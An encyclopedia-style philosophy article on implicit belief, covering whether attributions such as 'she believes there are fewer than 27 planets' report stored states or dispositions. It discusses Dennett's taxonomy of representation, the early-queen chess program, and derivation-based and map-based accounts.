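# Implicit belief attributions: reports of present mental states or of dispositions to form beliefs when prompted

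## Beliefs a person has never thought about

In the philosophy of mind, an implicit belief is one that people attribute to someone who has no stored mental record of exactly that content. In a typical example, a woman learned at school that the solar system has eight planets. It seems natural to say that she also believes it has fewer than 27, although she has probably never thought about whether it does.

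There are good reasons to say that a person who learned at school how many planets the solar system has also believes that it has fewer than 27, even if she has never thought about it. If asked, she agrees at once, and she would be surprised to hear that there were 30. If a toy shop sold a box of 27 model planets, she would assume that some were moons or came from science fiction. But she passes the same tests for 28, 29 and every larger number she can understand, so one fact learned at school seems to give her endlessly many beliefs. A brain is finite, and nobody supposes that hers holds a separate record for each. Either some beliefs need no record of their own, or she has far fewer beliefs than ordinary talk suggests.

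The difficulty arises even without an infinite series such as the numbers. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Cynthia, who knows that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the door of her refrigerator. Presumably she also believes that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, and about four bottled beers in the usual place. Schwitzgebel supposes that nine features (location, price, brand, number and so on) can each take ten values, which gives a billion related beliefs. If Cynthia's mind held a separate record for only one in a hundred of them, it would hold ten million records about beer. This estimate is rough, since many of the combinations would be false of her refrigerator, but even if it were a thousand times too high, she would still need ten thousand records.

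Philosophers debated the problem from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, mostly under the name "tacit belief", and in Schwitzgebel's judgment the debate then faded. Some doubt that the problem needs a solution. On AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, one respondent gives the example of a two-armed person who implicitly believes that he has fewer than three arms. The respondent thinks that the everyday verb "believe" covers such cases, that psychology mainly needs the narrower notion of a stored belief, and that there is no reason to expect a precise analysis of the everyday notion. The respondent may be right about precision, but this leaves open whether the everyday statement, when true, is true because of a state the woman was in before anyone asked about 27 planets or only because she was ready to form the belief once the question came up.

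### Basic terms

A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. A belief attribution is a statement of the form "S believes that p", where S is the supposed believer and p is a proposition. The same attribution could in principle be true because of quite different facts about S.

One such fact might be that S has a representation of p, something in the mind that stands for the world being a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for several days, and then tells his daughter while they watch a video about molluscs. On the usual picture, Kai's memory kept a representation of the fact, and the video prompted him to retrieve it.

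How many representations a person needs depends partly on the form they take. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took them to be sentences in an inner "language of thought", while others compare them to maps. A map of the solar system showing eight planets also represents that there are fewer than nine, and fewer than 27, without a separate entry for either. The puzzle is therefore hardest for those who think of beliefs as stored sentences. It is less obvious how maps would help with beliefs about arithmetic.

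A stored representation is a belief only if the person can use it in reasoning and in deciding what to do. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich distinguishes beliefs from states that help to cause beliefs but lack both access to consciousness and what he calls inferential integration, the ability to combine freely with the person's other beliefs. A child's sense of depth, for instance, draws on information about the small differences between the images in her two eyes. She cannot report that information or reason from it, and few would say that she believes anything about retinal images.

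The other kind of fact that might make an attribution true is a disposition. H. H. Price's Gifford lecture *The Dispositional Analysis* sets out the standard account, on which a statement about a disposition amounts to a series of conditional statements. A rubber band is elastic if it would return to roughly its old length after someone stretched it, and to its old shape after someone bent it. It can be elastic even if nobody ever stretches it. Dispositions can also be brief. A plum is good to eat for a few days, and sealing wax is sticky only while it is in the flame and for some seconds afterwards. Appealing to dispositions doesn't settle what the woman in the planets case is disposed to do. She may be disposed to act and think like someone who already believes that there are fewer than 27 planets, or she may be disposed to acquire that belief, much as salt in a dry jar is soluble but not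 yet dissolved.

### Two distinctions that look alike

A belief is occurrent while a person is thinking of it, and dispositional while they hold it without thinking of it. Price had believed for many years, on his teachers' authority, that Rome was founded in 753 BC. If he had believed this only while he was thinking of it, he would have stopped believing it every time he fell asleep.

The distinction between explicit and implicit belief concerns storage. A belief is explicit if the mind holds a representation with exactly that content, available for use in reasoning and action, and implicit if the person has the belief without such a representation. Harman, in *Is There Mental Representation?*, writes that almost everyone believes that 104 + 3 = 107, but few people have that particular sum in their minds, even unconsciously. He adds that whether a belief is explicit is a separate question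 from whether it is occurrent. This matters because some philosophers use "dispositional" to mean "implicit", yet Price's belief about Rome was dispositional for most of his life while presumably being stored in his memory the whole time.

The two distinctions combine as follows. The examples in the left-hand column adapt one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| | Explicit | Implicit |
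|---|---|---|
| Occurrent | Harry looks at a plaid tie and thinks that plaid ties are hideous | No example, if thinking that p requires a representation of p |
| Dispositional | Harry is asleep, and his low opinion of plaid ties is in his memory | The woman knows that there are eight planets and has never wondered whether there are fewer than 27 |

The empty cell rests on the assumption that the woman's belief is explicit while she is thinking "there are fewer than 27 planets", since her mind then seems to contain a representation with that content. Harman is less sure. By an explicit belief he means one that is itself a real part of the causal order, able to bring about other beliefs and actions, and he worries that even conscious beliefs might not meet that definition. The strict dispositional theory that Price describes would leave the whole top row empty, because on that theory a person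 can entertain a proposition at a given moment, but believing never happens at a moment.

Never having considered a proposition is also different from not having stored it, though the two are easy to confuse. Harman notes that a defender of mental representation could hold that people have many explicit beliefs, most of which never become conscious. A commuter who passes the station clock every day might pick up that it hangs to the left of the ticket office, and keep a record of this for years without ever attending to it. A person can also consider a proposition and believe it without keeping the belief. Price's motorist sees a pool of water on the road ahead, and a second or two later decides that it was a mirage. A schoolboy who works out a long multiplication and forgets the answer by the evening has not kept his belief either, though he never changed his mind about it.

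Some cases from the psychology of memory fall between these. People who learned pairs of words two weeks ago may recall almost none of them and still learn the "forgotten" pairs faster the second time. They once considered the pairs and still retain something of them, but not in a form that lets them answer a question.

Price holds that believing a proposition requires having considered it. He argues that no matter how regularly people acted as if a diet rich in vitamins were good for them, they could hardly have believed that it was unless they had at some time entertained the thought. This requirement would rule out the belief about 27 planets. But the people in his example lived before anyone had the concept of a vitamin, while the woman in the planets case has every concept she needs. The example therefore supports a weaker condition, that a person must be able to understand p in order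 to believe it, which leaves unconsidered beliefs possible.

The word "implicit" has other uses. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, applies it to mental states whose content a person cannot put into words even with suitable prompting, such as a pianist's knowledge of how to play a piece. The belief about 27 planets is explicit by that standard, since the woman can state it when asked. Psychologists speak of "implicit attitudes", such as racial biases that they measure by how quickly people pair faces with pleasant or unpleasant words. These are a separate subject, because researchers dispute whether such biases are beliefs at all, and because they often conflict with what people sincerely say, while the belief about 27 planets conflicts with nothing the woman says.

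### Four test cases

Four cases show where accounts of implicit belief differ. In each, something raises the question whether p (the prompt), and the issue is what was true of the person beforehand.

(a) *There are fewer than 27 planets.* The person has stored the fact that there are eight. When prompted, she can infer the answer in one easy step, without new information. She answers immediately and without laborious calculation, as people do when asked Harman's question about 104 + 3.

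(b) *17 × 24 = 408.* The person knows her multiplication tables and can multiply 17 by 20 to get 340 and 17 by 4 to get 68, then add the two. The answer follows from what she knows as strictly as in case (a), but she has to work it out, and many people hesitate to say that she believed it beforehand. Schwitzgebel has a similar example in the proposition that 112 is not divisible by 3. Someone who knows the rule can work this out by adding the digits to get 4, which is not divisible by 3, but it seems wrong to him to say that she believed it before she did the sum. The line between (a) and (b) is unlikely to be sharp. Harman, in *Change in view* (2008), treats explicit belief as all or nothing, but implicit belief as a matter of how easily and automatically a person can infer something from what she explicitly believes. Someone practised at mental arithmetic might find 17 × 24 as easy as most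 people find 104 + 3.

(c) *This chair will hold me.* A man sits down while reading a letter, without testing the chair or giving it a thought. His belief seems to guide his actions already, since he would not have sat down if he had thought the chair was broken. The planets belief, by contrast, may have made no difference to anything the woman did before the question came up. Schwitzgebel's earlier blog post *what we believe* (2006) uses "implicit" for beliefs like the man's. His example is his own belief that the post would appear on the blog when he had finished it, which he took for granted and which guided what he did. What the man has stored is much less clear than in case (a). It might be a general belief that chairs hold people, a record of this particular chair, or just a habit of sitting. In a similar example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, a climber may believe that a ladder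 is stable and still check it, because so much depends on it. Unlike the man with the letter, the climber has considered whether it will hold.

(d) *There are more than three red books on the shelf in front of me.* The person is facing the shelf but has not looked at the books' colours. When someone asks, she looks and says yes, perhaps as fast as she would answer about the planets. But her answer depends on what is on the shelf when she looks. If someone had removed the red books a minute earlier, she would have said no, whereas a change in the number of planets would not alter her answer in case (a) until she heard about it. Attending to something in good viewing conditions is a standard way of acquiring a belief, so the case tests whether being ready to give the right answer is enough for already having the belief.

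### Four views

Philosophers have given four main accounts of what makes such attributions true. Those who take beliefs to be relations to mental representations, like Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), have usually held that a person implicitly believes p if p follows easily enough from her core beliefs, the ones she has explicitly stored. Others, including Robert Audi, distinguish believing from being disposed to believe, and on their view a person in many of these cases has no belief that p until the prompt leads her to form one. Dispositionalists, such as Schwitzgebel in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, hold that believing p is being disposed to act, think and feel in the ways typical of someone who takes p to be true, whatever the person has stored. The fourth view is that the attributions are only loosely true, as a convenient way of describing what a person knows or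 would say, and that strictly speaking she has no belief with that content.

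## Dennett's explicit, implicit and tacit representation

The four views differ partly over how a mind can contain information without keeping a record of it. Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways in "Styles of Mental Representation" (1983), reprinted in his book *The Intentional Stance*. He was writing about representation, not belief, and he looked at how computers represent things in order to find analogous features in people.

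### Four ways of containing information

Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, quotes Dennett's definition of explicit representation. A system represents information explicitly only if there is a physically structured object, such as a formula or a string of symbols, "in the functionally relevant place in the system". The object's elements must have an interpretation, as the words of a language do, and the system must have some mechanism for reading the object. A sentence on a sticker on a computer's case does not count, and neither does a file that no program on the computer can open.

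For Dennett, information is implicit if it follows logically from what the system stores explicitly. It is potentially explicit if the system can work it out and make it explicit. It is tacit if the system's workings embody it but the system stores neither it nor anything that implies it. Dennett admitted that he had given this last term "only an impressionistic, ostensive definition", meaning that he had mostly pointed to examples. None of these is the same as an implicit belief, and philosophers who write about "tacit belief" usually mean implicit belief, not Dennett's tacit representation.

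A small program can illustrate all four. Suppose it stores these sentences about a group of children:

- Ann is taller than Bea.
- Bea is taller than Cal.
- Cal is taller than Dev.
- If x is taller than y, and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z.

The program represents each of these explicitly. Together they imply that Ann is taller than Cal and that Ann is taller than Dev, so it represents both facts implicitly. Suppose that, to save time, the program applies the general rule only once per question and does not keep its results. It can then work out that Ann is taller than Cal, so that fact is potentially explicit as well as implicit, but it cannot work out that Ann is taller than Dev, which takes two applications. To apply the rule, the program must also be able to substitute names for x, y and z and draw the conclusion. None of the four sentences describes how to do this, so the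 program represents it only tacitly.

If the program could apply the rule ten times, or a million, it could work out more, but it would still implicitly represent things it could not work out. The axioms of arithmetic imply a sum for every pair of whole numbers, including numbers with more digits than any physical machine could write down. A program's search method can also keep it from reaching an answer that its stored sentences imply. The programming language Prolog normally follows one line of derivation to the end before it tries another, so it can get stuck on a line that never ends and never produces the answer.

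A system can also produce answers that nothing it stores implies. Suppose the programmer deletes the fourth sentence and writes the chaining of heights into the code instead. The program still answers that Ann is taller than Cal, but the remaining sentences do not imply this by their logical form, any more than "Ann admires Bea" and "Bea admires Cal" imply that Ann admires Cal. The answer is now potentially explicit without being implicit, and the general rule, which used to be explicit, has become tacit. The answer arguably still follows from what "taller" means, but a program that treats every fact it cannot find as false, as many databases do, can give answers that do not follow even from that. If asked whether Eve, who is not in its records, is taller than Ann, it answers no, although its records do not imply this and it may well be wrong.

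Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator. Spitzer (2016) explains in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* that the calculator explicitly represents the question "2 + 2", the answer and some interim results, but does not look up a rule that 2 + 2 = 4. Instead, engineers designed its circuits so that the answers would conform to arithmetic. A calculator that worked from a table of sums would represent those sums explicitly, but a user who saw only the keys and the display could not tell the two calculators apart. This suggests that a person's quick, correct answers do not show which kind of representation underlies them.

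What counts as explicit is also open to dispute. Chandler reports that the cognitive scientist David Kirsh would not call information explicit if a system needs time and effort to extract it. A telephone directory sorted by surname contains everyone's number, but finding out whose number ends in 4417 could take days. A computer that holds the directory represents the owner of that number explicitly by Dennett's definition but not by Kirsh's. Chandler thinks the difference matters little, because the information is explicit on either definition once the system has extracted and used it.

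### Why people do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs

People do not believe everything they represent implicitly in Dennett's sense. That would require that if S believes p₁, …, pₙ, and these together imply q, then S believes q. The woman who knows that there are eight planets would then believe not only that there are fewer than 27, but also every other logical consequence of her beliefs, however remote. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience, because the standard formal models of knowledge and belief have the same result. Such omniscience may be a harmless idealisation in a model of a perfect reasoner, but real people do not have it.

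The rules of chess, for instance, determine whether perfect play leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Nobody has worked out which, yet on this principle everyone who has learned the rules already believes the right answer. The principle also implies that people have beliefs they could not understand. "Snow is white" implies "snow is white or some quarks are strange", so a four-year-old who believes that snow is white would have a belief about quarks.

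*Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* adds a difficulty about people with conflicting beliefs, which almost everyone has. In standard logic, a contradiction implies everything. Suppose a man has stored both that his sister's birthday is on 3 May and that it isn't. From the first record it follows that either her birthday is on 3 May or Paris is in Peru. The second record rules out 3 May, so Paris is in Peru. This derivation takes two short steps, so saying that people believe only what follows quickly would not avoid the problem. Some logicians reject this form of inference, but that would not help with the chess example, which involves no contradiction.

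Dennett thought that implicit information could help predict what people do. In an example that Chandler discusses, four men have different explicit information, but each man's information implies that there has been a murder in Trafalgar Square. All four say yes when asked whether there has been one. Chandler replies that they say yes because each of them can derive the answer when asked. This seems right. If one of the men couldn't put his information together, nobody would expect him to say yes, even though his information would still imply the murder.

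Perhaps, then, a person believes what is both implicit and potentially explicit. This would rule out the chess example and the belief about quarks but not 17 × 24 = 408, so anyone who holds this view must also say how easy the derivation has to be.

### The chess program that brings its queen out early

Dennett's best-known example of an attribution with no matching representation comes from his review of Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. The designer of a chess program had criticized a rival program to him by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Chess teachers warn beginners against this because the opponent can attack the queen with less valuable pieces, developing them while the queen retreats. The remark was useful because one could usually count on chasing the program's queen around the board. The program contained many levels of explicit representation, but according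 to Dennett none of them included anything that meant "I should get my queen out early". The early queen moves emerged from processes that concerned other things.

This is a problem for Fodor, who held that anyone who has a belief or a desire stands in a corresponding relation to a mental representation. If the designer's remark is literally true, the program has a belief without a corresponding mental representation.

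Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that his claim was about "core cases". He compared the word "belief" to "water". People once applied "water" to many liquids, but chemists found that H₂O is what quenches thirst in all of them, so pure H₂O is now the central case and muddy water counts as water only derivatively. Fodor thought that explanations that mention beliefs similarly succeed because of representations that cause behaviour. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, quotes the resulting slogan, "No intentional causation without explicit representation", and explains that it covers only attitudes actively producing behaviour. A person may have other beliefs in a dispositional sense, but on Fodor's view these do not cause what she does.

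The reply also depends on a distinction between rules and the data to which a system applies them. Fodor accepted that a system need not represent all its rules. Some must be built in, because a system that had to read a rule before taking any step would need a further rule for applying the first, and another for applying that, and would never get started. For Fodor, whether the chess program represents "get the queen out early" depends on whether consulting that rule is a step in its operation. In Dennett's program it presumably isn't, so the thought never occurs in the program and never causes a move. But the program does compute with the positions on the board, so it must represent them explicitly.

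This reply protects Fodor's slogan, but representationalists must still decide whether belief attributions outside the core are true. If they are, believing something does not require a representation of it. Beliefs with representations would then be the exception, since most of what people believe has no record of its own, and *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* calls this a substantial retreat from what representationalists ordinarily say. If the attributions are false, representationalists must explain why they predict behaviour so well.

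One could take a middle position on the belief about 27 planets and say that it counts as a belief because it follows from a stored one. This does not help with the chess program, because nothing the program stores implies that the queen should come out early. Fodor can deny that the program has this belief, and few people would object. It is harder to deny that the man who sits down while reading a letter believes that the chair will hold him, yet he may not have a stored premise that implies this either.

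Dennett does not have to make this choice, because he holds that a system believes whatever we need to attribute to it to predict its behaviour well (he calls this way of predicting "the intentional stance"). But others have thought that attributing beliefs can be useful without being good science. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, recalls that W. V. Quine considered talk of beliefs and desires indispensable in daily life but "an essentially dramatic idiom".

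### What could be going on inside the program

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks what makes the designer's remark appropriate. A program can construct representations while it runs, so reading the code would not settle whether it represents the goal. The code might contain a rule to adopt, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece. If those circumstances regularly arose early in the game, the program would construct the goal "deploy the queen", and the remark would describe an explicit representation. Cummins finds this possibility boring and assumes that the program never constructs such a goal.

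Even so, a program can carry information in its flow of control, the order in which it does things. Cummins imagines a system for finding faults in circuits that checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. Whenever it is checking capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, even if its memory contains no record of this. A chess program might come to favour early queen moves in a similar way. Suppose it considers its pieces from least to most valuable, and goes on to the next piece only if it finds no acceptable move with the current one. The programmer expects this to delay queen moves, but he designed the move-scoring routine with the later stages of the game in mind, so it rewards aggression. Few opening moves with minor pieces are aggressive enough to pass, so the program turns to the queen much too early.

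Some of the information may lie outside the program. Directions that consist only of left turns, right turns and numbers of houses to pass will take a visitor to Cummins's house, but they don't specify where it is. Someone with such directions to his house and to a friend's would have to follow them or trace them on a map to tell whether both led to the same address. Similarly, a chess program might try to control the centre of the board with tactics that good opponents can frustrate, until it can protect its knights only by moving its queen. The early queen move then results from the program's tactics together with its opponents' usual replies. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out is then really the opponent's goal.

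He then supposes that the programmer did write an instruction to deploy the queen early, and argues that even this would not give the program the belief. The program executes the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. It does represent the board position, and it can use that representation as a premise in reasoning and, if it can learn, revise it in light of evidence. It can't do either with the instruction. The program's text may be stored on a disk, but the system that runs the chess program reads it, and the chess program itself has no access to it.

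Another of Cummins's examples is closer to human belief. Someone whose toaster won't start may remember that unplugged appliances don't work, and infer that she should check the plug. An expert just checks it. If he has the rule "when it won't start, check the plug" in memory, he knows what to do, though his knowledge differs from hers. If the rule is only an instruction that he carries out, then on Cummins's view he doesn't know or believe it, even though it explains what he does. The same would be true of the man with the letter if he merely has a habit of sitting on chairs.

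Cummins's test of response to evidence is less decisive than his test of use as a premise. A chess program might change the order in which it considers its pieces after losing a hundred games. Its tendency to move the queen early would then respond to evidence, but the program still could not use that tendency as a premise. Cummins's argument therefore depends mainly on the premise test, which is close to Stich's requirement that a belief combine freely with the person's other beliefs.

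Chandler tries to allow for beliefs that meet neither of these tests. On his proposal, a creature tacitly believes that certain conditions hold if some trait of it can perform its function only under those conditions, and no other part of it checks whether they hold. The man sitting down would believe the chair will hold him, because his way of sitting works only on chairs that do. The planets would not believe Kepler's laws, although they move in accordance with them, because their motion has no function. The proposal is permissive, however. Chandler accepts a parallel account of desire on which a fungus that strangles roundworms wants to kill them. He also says the chess program wants to get its queen out early, because its designer built it to produce that result. In Cummins's version, the designer was trying to prevent that result, so by Chandler's own standard the program would have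 no such desire.

### Whether tacit representation is representation

William Ramsey doubts that tacit representations represent anything. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) asks how a supposed representation actually serves as one in the system that contains it. He calls this the job-description challenge. Symbols in a traditional computer program can meet it, for instance when they stand for the parts of something the program is modelling. Researchers who posit tacit representations argue that because a system's whole architecture causes the right outputs, it encodes the system's know-how. Ramsey thinks this confuses representing something with having a disposition.

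In the book's first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, he asks readers to imagine an account of some mental capacity that doesn't appeal to representations. That account would have to describe some internal mechanism that produces the capacity. But if any such mechanism counts as representing the know-how behind its own performance, a purely mechanical account of the mind becomes almost inconceivable. The claim that minds use representations should be falsifiable by research, but on this usage it isn't.

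Spitzer defends tacit representation with two conditions from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A representation must carry information about something and have the function of carrying it. Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because carrying that information is not its function. Spitzer argues that the calculator's circuits meet both conditions, since they carry information about how to do arithmetic and engineers designed them to carry it.

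Spitzer's case for the first condition relies on an everyday sense of "information" that she admits is vague. In Dretske's stricter sense, a state carries information about something if it reliably varies with it, as a fuel gauge varies with the level in the tank. Neither the calculator's circuits nor the truths of arithmetic change, so one can't vary with the other. It is also more natural to say that the circuits' function is to add than to say that it is to inform anything about addition. Ramsey seems to have the stronger argument here. Even if Spitzer is right, she has shown only that the calculator represents how to add, and it still could not use what it represents as a premise.

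### Which of these a person has before the question comes up

An explicit representation is a present state of a person, and it is a belief if she can use it in reasoning and action. An implicit representation is a logical consequence of her explicit ones and adds nothing to what is in her head. For example, "there are eight planets" would imply "there are fewer than 27" even if nobody had ever thought about planets. Before she considers the question, she explicitly represents only that there are eight, and philosophers disagree about whether she already believes that there are fewer than 27.

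Potentially explicit information also involves an ability she has now. But it is an ability to produce a representation she does not yet have, which sounds more like a disposition to believe than a belief. In the planets case she has both this ability and the record. Part of the ability may itself be tacit, since she may never have stored that 8 is less than 27 and may simply be able to compare numbers. The same description fits 17 × 24 = 408, except that working it out takes longer.

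Tacit representation, if it is representation, is also present in her and may already be affecting what she does, so it is a natural candidate for the belief about the chair. But if the man with the letter has only a way of sitting that works on sound chairs, he cannot infer from it that the chair would also hold his brother, who weighs the same. If he can infer this, he probably has some stored belief about chairs.

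The red books case fits none of Dennett's categories. The person facing the shelf has stored nothing that implies how many red books there are, and she cannot work it out from what she knows. She will answer quickly and correctly because she can see the books. A readiness to answer is therefore not enough to show that the woman in the planets case already believes that there are fewer than 27. The obvious further support for that claim is the stored belief from which her answer follows.

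## The view that implicit beliefs are carried by stored ones

The usual representationalist answer is that a person has a finite stock of core beliefs, each stored separately in memory, and implicitly believes whatever follows from them quickly or obviously enough. On this view, someone who has stored that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than 27, and fewer than 28, without storing anything more. The answer has wide appeal because representationalism does. Schwitzgebel rejects representationalism, but in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) he calls it probably the dominant model of belief in recent academic philosophy.

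This answer is attractive partly because it explains how beliefs change together. If the woman heard that astronomers had found a ninth planet, she would stop believing that there are fewer than nine, without having to go through a list of consequences and correct each one. The answer also fits people's ability to think things that nobody has thought before, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example that river bottoms are usually not composed of blue beads. If thoughts are built from reusable parts, as sentences are, a finite memory can produce this thought when someone needs it. Stich notes in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* that those who take beliefs to be sentences in the head also appeal to grammar, since we attribute a belief by embedding a sentence after "believes that", much as we do after "said that".

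None of this proves that implicit beliefs need explicit ones. Harman considers an argument that implicit mental representation requires explicit mental representation, because something can be implicit only in the content of something explicit. He thinks a behaviourist could reject this without logical error. He finds plausible the weaker claim that our best current account of implicit representation assumes explicit representation, and he admits that this account is little more than common sense.

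The usual starting points are Hartry Field's article "Mental Representation" (1978), Dennett's book *Brainstorms* (1978) and William Lycan's "Tacit Belief" (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Dennett with the suggestion that an implicit belief need only be "swiftly derivable" from an explicit one, and cites Field and Lycan on the point that swiftness is a matter of degree. Field and Lycan were representationalists who needed to allow for beliefs without stored records, while Dennett used such beliefs against Fodor. Lycan especially needed to allow for them because he treated the words after "believes that" as a sample of the mental sentence that the believer has stored. Taken strictly, that would make it false that the woman believes there are fewer than 27 planets.

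### Counting the steps

The proposal can be stated exactly. Let C be the set of S's core beliefs, and let d(p) be the number of steps in the shortest derivation of p from C, where each step applies one rule of inference that S can use. Then for some fixed number k:

S implicitly believes p if and only if 1 ≤ d(p) ≤ k.

Suppose k is 3, and that Ruth has stored five facts about a key:

- The key is in the tin.
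- The tin is in the drawer.
- The drawer is in the desk.
- The desk is in the study.
- The study is in the house.

She can also infer that x is in z from the premises that x is in y and y is in z. She needs one step to infer that the key is in the drawer, two for the desk, three for the study, and four for the house. The last inference can't be made in fewer steps, because there are five links to combine and each step joins only two into one. So Ruth believes that the key is in the study and that the study is in the house, but she does not believe that the key is in the house. This is hard to accept, since she would immediately say yes if asked whether it is.

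The natural repair is to let implicit beliefs serve as premises too, but this in effect removes the limit, even if k is 1. "The key is in the house" is then one step from two things that Ruth believes, so she believes it, and the same reasoning applies to whatever is one step from that. Since any derivation consists of single steps, Ruth would believe the last line of every derivation that starts from her core beliefs, which brings her close to logical omniscience again.

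A defender of the limit therefore has to say that only core beliefs count as premises. One reason to say this is that an implicit belief has no record of its own, so Ruth cannot reason from it until she derives it. But if she happens to think that the key is in the study, and remembers having thought so, that belief joins the core. "The key is in the house" is then one step away, so on this view she has acquired a belief about the house by thinking about the study. Something like this does happen in arithmetic, where working out one product can bring others within easy reach, but it seems wrong to say that it happens with the key.

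The number of steps also depends on what we treat as one step. If Ruth's mind could run through a whole chain of containers in one operation, the conclusion about the house would be one step away. Logicians also choose what to allow as a single step when they set up a proof system, so a proof that takes ten lines in one system may take two in another. A value for k therefore means nothing until we know which inferences a particular person makes in a single step, and these may differ between Ruth and her brother.

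### What should set the limit

Dennett's word "swiftly" suggests a time limit. But if Ruth slept badly and takes three times as long to answer simple questions, she has not lost thousands of beliefs overnight. Specifying normal conditions can deal with this case. Slow but trivial inferences are harder to classify. Most English speakers can work out that no month's name begins with B by running through all twelve. Each step is easy, but the process takes several seconds, and it is not clear whether they believed the conclusion beforehand.

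Harman combines effort and obviousness by requiring that a person's explicit beliefs obviously imply the proposition and that she can reach it from them "without any real thought". Obviousness to the person seems the best candidate for fixing k. A strong chess player may see at a glance that White can force checkmate in two moves, while a beginner who knows the same rules and has memorised the same position does not. It seems right that only the strong player believed it before anyone asked. But we mostly find out what is obvious to someone by looking at what she accepts readily when asked, so the limit on derivation starts to look like a disposition.

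Whatever sets the limit, it will be vague. That is not much of an objection, since "believes" is a vague word and people do hesitate over cases such as 17 × 24 = 408. Vagueness even helps with the key example, where the absurd verdict came from a sharp cut-off between the third step and the fourth. With a vague limit, "the key is in the house" is just a slightly less clear case of belief than "the key is in the study". The principle that anything one obvious step from a belief is also a belief then resembles the principle that losing one hair never makes a man bald, in that each application seems plausible but the principle can't be true in general.

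Representationalists usually take the boundary between core and implicit beliefs to be sharp, because a record is either in memory or it isn't.

### Maps and sentences

Much of the trouble with counting steps comes from thinking of core beliefs as sentences. Suppose Ruth instead stores something like a floor plan, with a mark for the key. The mark is inside the outlines of the tin, the drawer, the desk, the study and the house, so the fact that the key is in the house is no further from what she has stored than the fact that it is in the tin.

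Maps also help explain how beliefs change together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, moving a mountain north on a map automatically changes its distance from the coast and the direction of the hike to the oasis. If the belief is stored as the sentence "the mountain peak is 15 km north of the river", a person who changes "15 km" to "20 km" must still infer the other changes. People do not seem to make all these inferences all the time, which counts in favour of maps.

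Inconsistent beliefs are harder to explain if beliefs are stored as maps. Suppose Ruth lent the key to her brother and has half forgotten it. When she wants to open the door she looks in the tin, but when she thinks about her brother she reminds herself to ask for the key back. A list of sentences can include both "the key is in the tin" and "my brother has the key", but a map can show the key in only one place. A defender of maps can say that Ruth has two maps, but must then explain how they are related and why so much of one repeats the other. People often fail to update every belief that a change affects, so it is sometimes an advantage of the sentence view that these updates require inference.

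Indefinite beliefs are also hard to represent on a map. A person can believe that there are some lakes east of the mountain without having a view about their number, exact location or shape. A cartographer has to either draw particular lakes or invent a symbol that means "some lakes around here", and the more such symbols the map needs, the more it resembles a language.

If beliefs are stored as maps, there still has to be a limit on which implicit beliefs they carry. A road map of twenty towns determines the shortest round trip through all of them, but a driver who has memorised the map may have no idea which trip that is. Her beliefs have to depend on what she can easily read off the map, and "easily" is as vague here as it was for derivations.

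People could store beliefs in both formats. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, defend a version of representationalism on which people store beliefs in diverse formats. This seems sensible, since a floor plan is a good way to store where the key is but is no use for storing the multiplication table.

### Which stored states are core beliefs

The core cannot include everything a person has stored. Some stored states, which Stich calls "subdoxastic", help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves. In one of his examples, people with no training in grammar can usually tell whether a new sentence of their language is grammatical. Suppose, as Stich does for the sake of argument, that they do this by means of stored rules, including rule r, and that one speaker believes that if r is a rule of his language, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken.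 If the stored rule were a core belief, he would be one easy step from concluding that Chomsky is seriously mistaken, and the theory would imply that he already implicitly believes it. In fact he does not draw that conclusion, although a linguist who believed r would. The stored rule leads only to a narrow range of beliefs about sentences, so it lacks the inferential integration that Stich requires of beliefs.

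Another of Stich's examples is closer to the puzzle about implicit belief. The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one of which had been retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in that photograph, but they could not say why, and most could not point to any difference. Presumably some state in each man registered the size of the pupils. Stich grants that some of the men might have noticed the difference if asked about it, so they may have been ready to give the right answer, like the woman in the planets case. He still denies that they already believed the pupils were larger. A question about the pupils would have started the process of forming a belief, whereas asking a woman her mother's maiden name brings to mind a belief she has had all along. His evidence is that a man who thought the girl's earlobes were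 also larger in the retouched photograph would not have concluded that several of her features were larger, unless he had first become aware of the pupils.

Harman had earlier argued that perception involves inference from the stimulation of the retina. Since a perceiver uses this stimulation as people use beliefs in inference, he thought there was some reason to say that the perceiver believes it. Stich agrees that perception may involve inference, but concludes that inference can also involve states other than beliefs. Anyone who wants to explain implicit beliefs by derivation has good reason to side with Stich. On Harman's view, the person facing the shelf might count as believing that it holds more than three red books before she paid any attention to their colours, just because light from the books was reaching her eyes.

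### The Problem of Tacit Belief

Even if we know what kind of state a core belief is, we still have to say which ones a person has. Schwitzgebel presses this point against what he calls industrial-strength representationalism, which he finds in Fodor and in the contemporary philosopher Eric Mandelbaum. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* lists four commitments of that view. Two of them, called Kinematics and Specificity, concern how beliefs cause actions. The other two concern storage:

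- **Presence:** in standard cases, believing p requires a representation with the content p somewhere in the mind.
- **Discreteness:** in standard cases, such a representation is either present or absent, and never, say, 23% present.

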